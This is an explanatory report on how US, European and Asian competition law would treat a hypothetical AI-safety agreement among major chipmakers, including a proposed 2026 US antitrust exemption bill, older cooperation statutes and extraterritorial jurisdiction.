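# Non-US chipmakers and the competition laws of several countries in AI safety agreements

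## The chip supply chain and the agreements it might be asked to join

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits cartels and the abuse of market power. It limits what companies may agree with one another and has no general exception for agreements with a good purpose. This is a problem for people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the measures they favour require several companies to act together by sharing warnings, adopting a common standard, or holding back a product until outsiders have tested it. Proposals in the United States would give such agreements an exemption, meaning a rule or decision under which an agreement does not breach a given competition law.

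The most capable AI systems run on chips whose production depends on firms in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Those firms are subject to European, Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean competition law as well as American law, and an exemption passed by the US Congress would change only American law. A safety agreement that includes the chipmakers therefore has to be lawful in several jurisdictions.

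### Who makes an advanced AI chip

The chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines. These machines use light to copy a chip's pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells chipmakers machines that print with it. Its newest models, called High NA, print even finer lines and cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

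Between exposures, a wafer passes through many other machines. The Japanese company Tokyo Electron makes equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive film, develops the printed pattern, etches it into the surface and deposits new layers. It faces more competition than ASML does, much of it from American companies. One rival, Applied Materials, tried to merge with it but gave up in 2015 after the US Department of Justice objected. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), a survey of 25 companies in the AI industry, found little antitrust action in the chain and named this episode one of the two most noteworthy cases.

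The machines go to fabricators, also called foundries when they make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4 percent for the Chinese firm SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap power-management parts. But Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor specialist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, told a meeting of competition officials that only TSMC and Samsung can make cutting-edge AI chips at the necessary scale. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026)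 includes his remarks.

An AI processor also needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and mount the stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. Kleinhans said that every chip for training AI models in the cloud depends on HBM. Three companies supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent of the HBM market, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent for the second quarter of 2026 (the figures are rounded). Samsung had 15 percent a year earlier.

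Samsung may have taken the lead since. The Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on regional export statistics, so the margin is rough. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake SK Hynix in 2027. Either way, two of the three suppliers are competing hard for the same customers, and competition law exists to protect that rivalry.

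The biggest of those customers is Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factories. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's own designs making up much of the rest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives a similar figure, about three-fifths, and also lists AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei as competitors.

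Competition law treats agreements between competitors, which lawyers call horizontal, with much more suspicion than agreements between supplier and customer, which they call vertical. The relations among the firms just described, leaving out Micron, are as follows.

| Firm | Home | Main product | Competes with | Sells to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines | None of the others | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix |
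| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching and deposition machines | None of the others, for the most part | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Fabrication | Samsung | Nvidia |
| Samsung | South Korea | Fabrication and memory | TSMC, SK Hynix | Nvidia |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | Memory | Samsung | Nvidia |
| Nvidia | United States | Chip design | None of the others | Cloud companies and AI developers |

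Only two of the fifteen pairs among the six firms are plainly competitors, and Samsung is in both. It competes with TSMC in fabrication and with SK Hynix in memory. The other pairs either trade with each other or have no direct dealings. An agreement among all six would therefore be mostly vertical, but horizontal between Samsung and each of these two competitors.

### Why safety proposals turn to these firms

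An agreement could set conditions on the development of powerful AI through the developers or through the firms that supply chipmakers. There are many developers, in many countries, and new ones can start up. By contrast, Kleinhans told the OECD meeting that each step of chip production relies on specialised inputs, and that often only one to three firms in the world supply a critical one. A condition that ASML attaches to its machines, for example, reaches every factory that uses EUV light.

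Chips are also physical goods. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, and Aguirre chose to study computing power because it is easy to measure and its use is easier to restrict than that of the other two. Someone can carry an algorithm out of a building on a memory stick, but chips leave customs records and sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows how much an outsider can learn from these. Broadcom, which helps Google produce its in-house chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

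Developers cannot easily avoid the suppliers. Google and Amazon reduced their dependence on Nvidia by designing their own chips, but they do not generally manufacture them, and their designs still need a leading-edge foundry and high-bandwidth memory. China is a partial exception. Epoch AI's 10 percent includes chips that China makes itself, and Huawei runs large data centres on its own processors, though Epoch AI estimates that one of the biggest has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Restraints that bind only the six firms would not cover this production, and would give Chinese buyers and others a reason to expand it.

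The concentration that makes these firms useful for safety also makes an agreement among them legally risky. Aguirre noted that a concentrated chain could make it easier for the industry to settle on common standards, but that this coordination could look like collusion. He also noted that a policy of slowing AI development to deal with its risks may contradict an antitrust policy meant to increase competition.

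### The example agreement

To make the legal rules easier to follow, this report applies them to a hypothetical safety agreement, called the example agreement. It has four clauses, and its signatories are ASML, TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Tokyo Electron and Nvidia.

- Clause A (order reports): the parties tell one another about suspicious chip or equipment orders. The purpose is to catch a buyer who spreads a large purchase over several suppliers or hides behind a shell company. The worry is that reports on orders also inform Samsung about the customers of TSMC and SK Hynix, and competitors who know each other's business tend to compete less.
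- Clause B (location standard): the parties adopt one technical standard for verifying where an AI chip is. The purpose is to reveal chips that smugglers have diverted to a forbidden user or country. The worry is that the standard could shut out firms whose technology does not fit it, or add a cost that every buyer has to bear.
- Clause C (refusal to supply): the parties supply no AI developer that refuses independent safety evaluation. The purpose is to make testing a condition of getting the hardware, so that no developer gains by skipping it. The worry is that six firms acting together could drive a company out of business, since it would have nowhere else to buy.
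- Clause D (output cap): the parties limit production of advanced AI chips for six months. The purpose is to slow the growth of computing power while safety research and regulation catch up. The worry is that fewer chips mean higher prices, which is exactly what a cartel sets out to achieve.

The cap is a large intervention even though it lasts only six months. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, it rises by nearly 60 percent in six months, and a cap at today's level would prevent that increase.

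### What competition law forbids

Most competition statutes ban both harmful agreements between separate companies and abuse of market power by a single company. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and in many legal systems so does regularly exchanging plans that each side then acts on.

Competition law is harshest on competitors who agree on prices, divide up customers or limit output. American courts call such agreements illegal per se, and European Union law calls them restrictions "by object". In both systems, the authority can win without proving that anyone paid more, because these agreements do harm so regularly that a full inquiry into each is not worthwhile. Clause D falls squarely in this category because TSMC and Samsung would be agreeing on how many chips to make.

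Two of the six firms, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix), coordinated prices between 1998 and 2002 with other makers of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that in the United States Samsung paid $300 million and Hynix $185 million, both in 2005, and some Samsung executives went to prison. In 2010 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined nine companies a total of €331 million. Micron, which had also taken part, escaped the European fine by reporting the cartel. A court reviewing an output cap signed by Samsung and SK Hynix would know this history.

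Scarcity can sharply raise memory makers' revenue. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's figures, reports that in the third quarter the volume of DRAM shipped grew by only about 4 percent while revenue reached almost five times its level of a year before. This can be explained without a cartel, because demand from data centres ran ahead of supply and most of the big new factories will not open until 2028. But with buyers this eager, chipmakers who agreed to produce less might well earn more. Judges are reluctant to take the parties' word for their motives mainly because cutting output for safety looks the same from outside as cutting it for profit.

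If an agreement is not one of the condemned types, the authority or court conducts a longer inquiry into its effects. It works out which products compete with one another, how much of that market the parties hold, what would have happened without the agreement, and whether the agreement's benefits make up for the harm. Clause B would probably be assessed this way, since common technical standards often help buyers.

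Clause A is harder to classify because much depends on what a report contains. Helena Perrone, an economist at Toulouse Business School, warned the OECD meeting about partnerships in which firms share sensitive information such as demand forecasts, and orders also contain information about demand. A report that gives only a buyer's name and the ground for suspicion reveals fairly little, but adding quantities, prices and delivery dates would give a competitor a good deal of information. Sending everything through ASML would not solve the problem. If TSMC and Samsung each report to ASML, their common supplier, and ASML passes the information along, an authority can treat the arrangement as an exchange between the two competitors.

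As for clause C, American courts condemn some joint boycotts outright and weigh others by their effects. An important factor is whether the boycotting firms control something their target cannot do without, as they do here. Leaving the horizontal core out of the agreement would help only partly. The OECD report notes that vertical agreements are not illegal in themselves and that most jurisdictions judge them by their economic effects. But authorities worry about foreclosure, which means cutting a company off from supplies or customers it needs to compete. In 2022, the parties abandoned Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use, because authorities in several jurisdictions objected that Nvidia could restrict those rivals' access.

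Even without an agreement, the strongest firms could run into the second ban if they each refused to supply untested developers. A company is dominant when it can largely disregard its competitors, customers and suppliers in deciding how to behave. The law allows dominance but bans its abuse, which can include an unjustified refusal to supply. According to the OECD report, several companies in the AI chain are likely to meet the threshold for dominance, since they hold near-monopolies in certain technologies and earn large profits on them. ASML is the obvious case in EUV machines. TSMC's 72.5 percent share also suggests dominance, although an authority would first have to decide whether the relevant market is all contract chipmaking or only the advanced kind, where TSMC's position is probably stronger. SK Hynix could more easily contest a finding of dominance, because its share of HBM fell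 from 64 to 50 percent in a year.

Public authorities can enforce these rules by investigating, imposing fines and ordering companies to stop, and in some countries prosecutors can seek prison sentences. Private parties can also sue for damages. In the United States a successful claimant recovers three times its loss, so a cloud company that paid more for chips because of clause D, or a developer that lost its supply under clause C, would have a strong reason to sue. An authority that sympathises with the safety purpose can decide not to act against the example agreement, but private parties can still bring claims.

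How this would turn out for AI chips is partly guesswork. Several authorities have opened investigations into chip designers, but when the OECD wrote its report, none had completed an enforcement action that directly concerned the AI infrastructure chain. The report rates the risk of collusion as relatively low at the leading edge, where technology changes quickly and one firm is often far ahead, and higher in mature products sold by a few similar companies. By that reasoning, fabrication seems less prone to cartels than ordinary memory, but this would not protect firms that agreed in writing to limit production.

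### Cooperation that already takes place

Companies in this chain often work together. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung, three competing chipmakers, agreed to invest in ASML to speed up its research, and Aguirre judges their partnership essential to the development of EUV lithography. A joint effort that began in September 2026 is a useful comparison with the example agreement because it includes several of the same firms.

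The effort concerns the size of masks. ASML's existing EUV machines can print a chip of up to about 800 square millimetres, and Nvidia, Google and others design right up to that limit, according to Nellis's Reuters article *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*. The High NA machines print finer features but cover a smaller area at a time with today's six-inch masks, so a manufacturer has to stitch two exposures together to make a very large chip. A twelve-inch mask would make stitching unnecessary, but everyone who makes, moves or inspects masks would need new equipment, and no company can bring that about alone.

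ASML and TSMC formed an initiative on September 7 to move to larger masks, with a pilot line due by 2031 and readiness for production by 2033, according to TSMC (2026). ASML (2026) announced the next day that Samsung was joining, and SK Hynix told Reuters that it was considering whether to take part. Intel is already working on larger masks with ASML and a range of suppliers, which ASML says is helping to "drive standards, infrastructure, and technology advances". The expected benefit is commercial, as ASML's chief technology officer told Reuters that the machines' productivity would rise by 40 percent.

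So competitors are publicly agreeing on a technical standard with no safety exemption to protect them. Announcing the project does not clear it legally, and an authority could still object if, for example, the members kept the specifications from a rival. But agreements with this project's features usually survive an inquiry into their effects. The project is meant to make chips cheaper and more plentiful, and, as announced, it leaves each manufacturer to decide how many machines to buy, how much to produce and whom to sell to.

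Clause B could borrow much from this model, including open membership and published specifications, but it is weaker on benefits to buyers. A larger mask pays for itself in lower costs, and buyers may share the savings. A location check adds to the cost of the chip, while the gain in safety goes mostly to people who never buy one. Clauses C and D have no counterpart in the mask project because they take away decisions about customers and output that the project leaves to each firm.

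## What a US antitrust exemption covers and whether foreign chipmakers qualify

In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber of Congress introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation on AI safety from American antitrust law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105, with companion bill H.R. 9914 in the House) was written with American AI developers in mind. Senator Jim Banks said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, "American AI companies must be able to collaboratively defend against our adversaries". But the text is not limited to American AI developers, and ASML or TSMC could rely on parts of it, though it gives little help with the riskiest clauses of the example agreement.

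### What the bill exempts

The exemption applies only to cooperation that deals with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". There are six such risks:

- A "covered nation", or a body it controls, steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. This includes secret development meant to evade detection.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
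- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or on public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of the responsible people to oversee it, restrict it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or substantially helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or that serves a covered nation.

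The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* in Just Security. Distilling a model means training a new one on its outputs. The list of six dangers leaves out job losses and any general wish for more time, so a party to clause D (output cap) would have to tie the cap to one of those dangers and could not simply argue that regulators need six months to catch up.

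The bill permits two kinds of cooperation. Its sharing provision lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they do so in good faith and exclusively to deal with that risk, though the bill allows an insubstantial part to serve other purposes. Assistance includes software, data, staff and hardware, so a chipmaker could lend test chips to the other parties. Recipients must use the information or assistance for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. The sharing provision does not permit price-fixing, division of markets, monopolisation, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information.

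The delay provision goes further by letting companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI in order to reduce covered risks. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need approval or have to wait for a reply. The bill sets no limit on how long a restriction may last.

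The ban on boycotts and price-fixing applies only to the sharing provision. The sponsors promised in their press release to preserve existing protections against "price-fixing, monopolization, and other anticompetitive conduct", but the text does not repeat the ban for coordinated delays. A court could still refuse to protect a price-fixing scheme presented as a delay, because its members would struggle to prove that security was its only purpose. The text gives a court less guidance on a boycott with a real security purpose.

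A company that relies on either provision must prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning both are more likely than not. The exemption is therefore a defence that a company can raise once sued, and it does not prevent anyone from suing. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, and the exemption does not apply if the companies fail to prove their case or if the government shows that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall.

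Earlier drafts offered companies less protection. Representative Bob Latta's June proposal, printed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, but left it doubtful whether they could then agree on a delay. Senators Adam Schiff and Banks used nearly the same words in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on July 13. Both drafts also withdrew the exemption if the Attorney General determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. The bill introduced ten days later expressly covers agreements and requires the government to make its case in court.

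### Which laws the bill would lift

Conduct that meets the bill's conditions does not violate "any provision of the antitrust laws". The bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies a similar exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The definition, in 6 U.S.C. § 1501, covers the main federal antitrust statutes, chiefly the Sherman and Clayton Acts; the ban on unfair methods of competition that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces; and state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with these federal laws.

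All of these are American, so if TSMC proved that it met all the bill's requirements, it would defeat an antitrust claim in an American court, but the European Commission or the Korea Fair Trade Commission could still open a case about the same agreement. The exemption also helps a foreign firm only where American law applies to its conduct, and American law does not always apply to an agreement made and carried out abroad.

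State law may leave a gap in the exemption even inside the United States. If a state's antitrust law prohibited a delay that the federal bill allows, a plaintiff might argue that the state law is inconsistent with federal law, so it falls outside the definition and the exemption does not block it. The sponsors seem to have seen this problem, because they added that state laws count as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict", but this hardly settles what happens when they do. The companies would probably reply that federal law overrides a conflicting state law anyway. The exemption does not affect other kinds of claim, so a cloud company that did not receive the chips it had ordered could still sue for breach of contract.

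The notice for a coordinated delay would also be useful evidence against foreign parties outside the US. The bill exempts the notice from freedom-of-information requests and allows the Justice Department to use it only for the bill's injunction procedure, so it seems that the department could not pass it to a foreign authority. But the European Commission can demand documents from companies it investigates, and the bill does not control what ASML would have to hand over. Although the notice is written to gain protection in the US, it is a signed description of a plan to restrict something, and it names the participants.

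### Whether a foreign chipmaker counts as a "non-Federal entity"

The exemption covers "non-Federal entities", another term from the 2015 Act. The term includes any private entity, defined as any person, partnership, corporation or other commercial or nonprofit body. The definition has no nationality requirement, so ASML, Tokyo Electron and the others qualify by its ordinary meaning. The omission seems deliberate, because the drafters knew how to limit a rule to Americans. The same Act uses "United States person" where it requires the government to notify people whose personal information it has wrongly shared. A court might notice that Banks spoke only of American companies, but courts rarely let a sponsor's remark override clear words in a statute.

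The term "non-Federal entity" excludes any "foreign power", as defined in the US law on foreign intelligence surveillance (50 U.S.C. 1801). Foreign powers include foreign governments, their components, and any entity that a foreign government directs and controls.

The governments of Taiwan and South Korea have financial interests in their chipmakers. Taiwan's National Development Fund has long held about 6 percent of TSMC, and South Korea's National Pension Service owns shares in both Samsung and SK Hynix. These stakes give the governments a vote and some influence, but the exclusion requires government direction and control. A plaintiff would need evidence that officials in Taipei or Seoul ran the company. The Chinese foundry SMIC, which has large state investors, would have a much harder time avoiding the exclusion.

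A single order to join a safety agreement would probably not make TSMC an entity that Taiwan directs and controls. If the government took over the company's production plans in an emergency, however, TSMC might fall within the exclusion. It would then lose the American exemption when it was least free to leave the agreement. The bill does not specify how long such control has to last, and the 2015 definition was not written with chipmakers in mind.

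### The example agreement under the bill

Clause A (order reports) fits the sharing provision well when the parties suspect that a buyer is acting for China or another covered nation, because secret AI development by such a nation is a covered risk. Other suspicious orders would have to involve another risk on the bill's list, and a supplier often cannot tell what a buyer intends to train. The parties would have to leave prices out of the reports. The bill does not forbid sharing quantities and delivery dates, but Samsung would have to keep these details from staff who compete with TSMC and SK Hynix for customers. The more commercial detail a report contained, the harder it would be to prove that the exchange had no substantial purpose besides security.

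Under clause B (location standard), the sharing provision covers the joint technical work, including exchanges of prototypes. John Connell, Google's vice president for government affairs, welcomed the bill partly because it would help companies work on "much-needed standard and benchmarks", according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). But a promise to put the finished standard into every chip goes beyond exchanging information or assistance. The delay provision covers agreements, but only those that reduce risk by delaying or limiting AI, and a chip that reports its location does not by itself limit anything. Neither provision may therefore cover the promise. Even without an exemption, however, a well-designed standard has a fair chance of passing an ordinary inquiry into its effects, so the gap is less serious than it seems.

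Clause C (refusal to supply) is a boycott, which the sharing provision bans, so the parties would have to argue under the next provision that withholding chips from an untested developer limits the "development" and "training" of AI. The wording helps them because it does not require that the AI be their own. But American courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge may doubt that Congress banned boycotts in one provision and allowed them under another name in the next. The parties would also have to describe a specific risk in their notice. Refusing testing is not itself one of the six risks, and some developers who refuse might be building nothing dangerous. The clause would have a better chance if it named the dangerous capabilities that the tests look for and applied only to developers likely to produce them.

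Clause D is the worst fit. The delay provision names seven activities, all of them things people do with an AI system, and making chips is not among them. The bill's definition of AI, from a 2018 defence statute, includes systems built in physical hardware, but only if they perform tasks that call for something like human perception, learning or judgment. A new processor from TSMC performs no such tasks until someone runs software on it. The drafters also mention hardware, but only as a form of assistance under the sharing provision, which suggests that they thought of chips as something companies might lend to one another, not withhold.

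The parties' best argument relies on the phrase "otherwise limiting". Fewer chips mean less training, so a cap on chips limits the training of AI indirectly. A court could accept this, but the same argument would cover a cap on electricity or data-centre construction. A chip cap would also affect hospitals and weather services that buy the same processors for harmless work, so it would be hard to describe as a response to a specific risk. It would also be likely to raise the prices the parties receive, which would make it hard for them to prove that they had no substantial commercial motive. Even if they succeeded, the Justice Department could argue that the cap would strengthen Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers outside the agreement, and so increase the first risk on the bill's list. Congress could fix the wording by adding the production of AI hardware to the seven activities, but it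 would then be authorising something very close to an ordinary cartel.

### Two older statutes

Foreign companies can already cooperate under two US laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, encourages joint research and production. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the President organise agreements between companies for national defence.

| | 2026 bill | National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Section 708 |
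|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Defence to an antitrust claim | No automatic illegality, and single instead of triple damages | Defence to an antitrust claim |
| Government's role | Receives notice of coordinated delays | Receives a notice and publishes a summary | Initiates, approves and supervises the agreement |
| Foreign companies | Eligible unless they are a "foreign power" | Eligible, with extra conditions for joint production | Eligible as "any person" |
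| Limits on the parties' own chip output | Doubtful | Excluded | Possible |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15, Chapter 69*) requires courts to weigh a joint venture's effects before condemning it, and reduces the damages if the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. It does not make any agreement lawful. Developing and testing a way to verify a chip's location would qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how the members supply their own products, such as clause C, and agreements that restrict production outside the venture, such as clause D. It also would not protect a promise to sell only chips that contain the location check. Clause A has little to do with research or production, and the Act excludes most exchanges of sales information between competitors.

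The parties could instead develop clause B through a standards organisation with open membership, balanced interests and a right of appeal. The Act protects such an organisation but not the participating companies, so a plaintiff could still seek triple damages from Samsung or Nvidia.

Foreign members face additional conditions, which don't apply to joint research, if the venture makes something. Suppose the six firms jointly produced a small security chip for location checks. Under section 4306 of Title 15, they would get the reduction in damages only if the principal factories were in the United States or its territories. Every member, and everyone who controls a member, would also have to be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats Americans no worse than its own nationals in joint production ventures. This second condition requires only equal treatment, so ASML could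 qualify even if the Netherlands did not exempt the chip from competition law. All six firms would lose the reduction for their joint production if one member's country failed this test, or if they made the chip in Taiwan, however fairly Taiwan treated American companies.

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that this Act is of little use for AI safety, because researchers who find a danger cannot wait for a formal contract before discussing it. The objection is fair for AI labs but weaker for chipmakers, who plan hardware years ahead and would need a written agreement for a common standard anyway.

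Section 708, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is broader and much more burdensome. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC then attend the meetings where companies draft the agreement. The official in charge must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it, and officials can end it at any time. Companies must open their minutes and records to inspection and prove that their actions were within the agreement's scope.

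In return, the government can approve conduct that the other two laws exclude or may not cover. Section 708 has no list of forbidden restrictions, so it could in principle cover clauses C and D, but only if the President wanted them. A president could plausibly see untested AI in hostile hands as a threat to national defence, but is much less likely to think that American defence requires fewer advanced chips, at least while China goes on making its own.

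The US government is now using this power for nuclear fuel. The executive order calls for agreements with "domestic nuclear energy companies" (Federal Register, 2026), and the Justice Department has approved a consortium that covers the supply chain from mining to reprocessing. The restriction to domestic companies comes from the order, so a later order could invite foreign chipmakers. Taiwan and South Korea might object to American officials supervising the commercial decisions of TSMC or Samsung.

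### The dispute in Washington

The political debate is about AI labs, and chipmakers rarely come up in it. In June, Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, set out the labs' antitrust problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He discusses an essay in which the AI developer Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. He argues that such a pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Inspections and penalties would make the pause more credible, but they would also prove that an agreement existed.

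Felstead doubts that a good motive would protect the labs even if a court weighed the pause's effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on the judgment that competition serves the public. Felstead allows that a court might treat AI labs more leniently, since the dangers are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. He still thinks the labs' lawyers would advise against a pause because of the risk of triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general.

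The debate intensified in September 2026, when leading labs made public statements about a slowdown and private plaintiffs brought a class action on September 18. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used "moat-digging" to mean that the companies were trying to protect their position from competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

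These critics mostly objected to a broad exemption for a slowdown, and the July bill is narrower. But its delay provision raises the same suspicion, because established labs could use a delay to protect their lead. Chipmakers would face at least as much suspicion, because they could profit from scarcity.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether competing AI firms needed special protection to coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a statutory exemption but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One cited a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected to letting agencies weigh lost competition against safety, arguing that they lack the expertise and that advocates of other social goals would soon seek the same treatment. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4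 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Schnabel and Crane reply that guidance cannot bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. They note that the agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law was no obstacle to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, yet Congress still found it necessary to pass the 2015 Act. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, whose director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. This is useful evidence that lawyers are cautious, but much of it comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Schnabel and Crane concede that rivalry also keeps the labs from cooperating. Their own organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the sponsors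 on the bill. Google, the safety group Encode AI and several trade associations also support it, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).

It is uncertain whether Congress will pass an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in 2026, though its headline describes only an attempt. The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on July 23, and the tracking service FastDemocracy (2026) showed no further step in late August. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes by early January 2027.

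## When a country's competition law reaches agreements made abroad

The signatories of the example agreement could not choose which competition laws applied to them by choosing where to meet. For example, makers of capacitors, which store electric charge in nearly all electronic devices, colluded for years, largely at meetings in Japan. Authorities in Japan, the United States, the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan each punished them under their own laws.

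A country's law has extraterritorial reach when it applies to conduct outside the country's territory. A competition law can apply to an agreement made abroad without the agreement breaking it, and an authority may choose, out of respect for another state, not to enforce a law that applies.

### Four grounds for jurisdiction

A state's jurisdiction is clearest over what happens on its own territory. If clause D (output cap) also bound TSMC's factory in Arizona, TSMC would be cutting production in the United States, and it would matter little that its managers had signed the agreement in Asia.

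States can also regulate their own nationals abroad, and some do so in criminal and tax law, but competition law makes little use of nationality. A US House committee wrote in 1982 that American ownership alone should not bring a deal between two foreign firms under American antitrust law, a passage Judge McKeown quoted in *United States v. Hui Hsiung* (2014). Likewise, TSMC is subject to Taiwanese competition law mainly because it produces and sells in Taiwan, so moving its registered office would change little.

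Another ground is implementation, where companies make an agreement abroad but carry it out within the territory, typically by selling there at the agreed price. The fourth is the effects test, under which a country may apply its competition law to foreign conduct that has sufficient effects on its market, even if the companies did nothing there.

The difference between implementation and effects matters most for agreements to withhold something. A cartel that sells in Germany at fixed prices implements its agreement there. Chipmakers who produce less, or who refuse under clause C to supply a German developer, may not act in Germany at all, even though their agreement affects German buyers.

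An authority also needs a way to collect its fines. A small foreign firm with no assets in the country might ignore a fine, but TSMC has factories in the United States, Japan and Germany, and the other five firms have too much business abroad to ignore one.

### The American statute

American courts have used an effects test since 1945, when an appeals court decided *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. Producers from Canada and Europe had set up a Swiss company that limited how much aluminium each could produce, much as clause D would limit chips. The court held that the Sherman Act covered agreements made abroad if the parties intended to affect American imports and did affect them. In *Hartford Fire* (1993) the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act applies to foreign conduct that was meant to produce, and did produce, a substantial effect in the United States.

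Congress narrowed this reach in 1982 with the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA), partly to reassure American exporters that they could cooperate in ways that harmed only foreign markets. The text is a single long sentence with exceptions inside exceptions, which the U.S. Code prints as *Conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations* (2024). A court can work through it in four steps:

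1. It asks whether the conduct involves imports into the United States. If so, the FTAIA's limits do not apply, and the Sherman Act covers the conduct in the ordinary way.
2. If the conduct involves other trade with foreign nations, the Sherman Act does not apply unless the next two conditions are both met.
3. The conduct must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on commerce inside the United States, on imports, or on the business of someone who exports from the United States.
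4. That effect must itself give rise to a claim under the Sherman Act.

If the only qualifying effect is on exports, the Sherman Act covers only injury to export businesses in the United States. This could matter for clause D, because chipmakers that produce less may buy fewer machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials. However, a supplier's lost sales probably would not satisfy the fourth step, since antitrust law mainly protects a cartel's buyers and competitors.

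Courts disagree about what "direct" means. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, requires the effect to be an immediate consequence of the conduct. McKeown notes that the Second and Seventh Circuits, which include New York and Chicago, find this too strict and require only a reasonably close causal connection. On this point, a plaintiff with a component case would therefore do better in New York or Chicago than in San Francisco.

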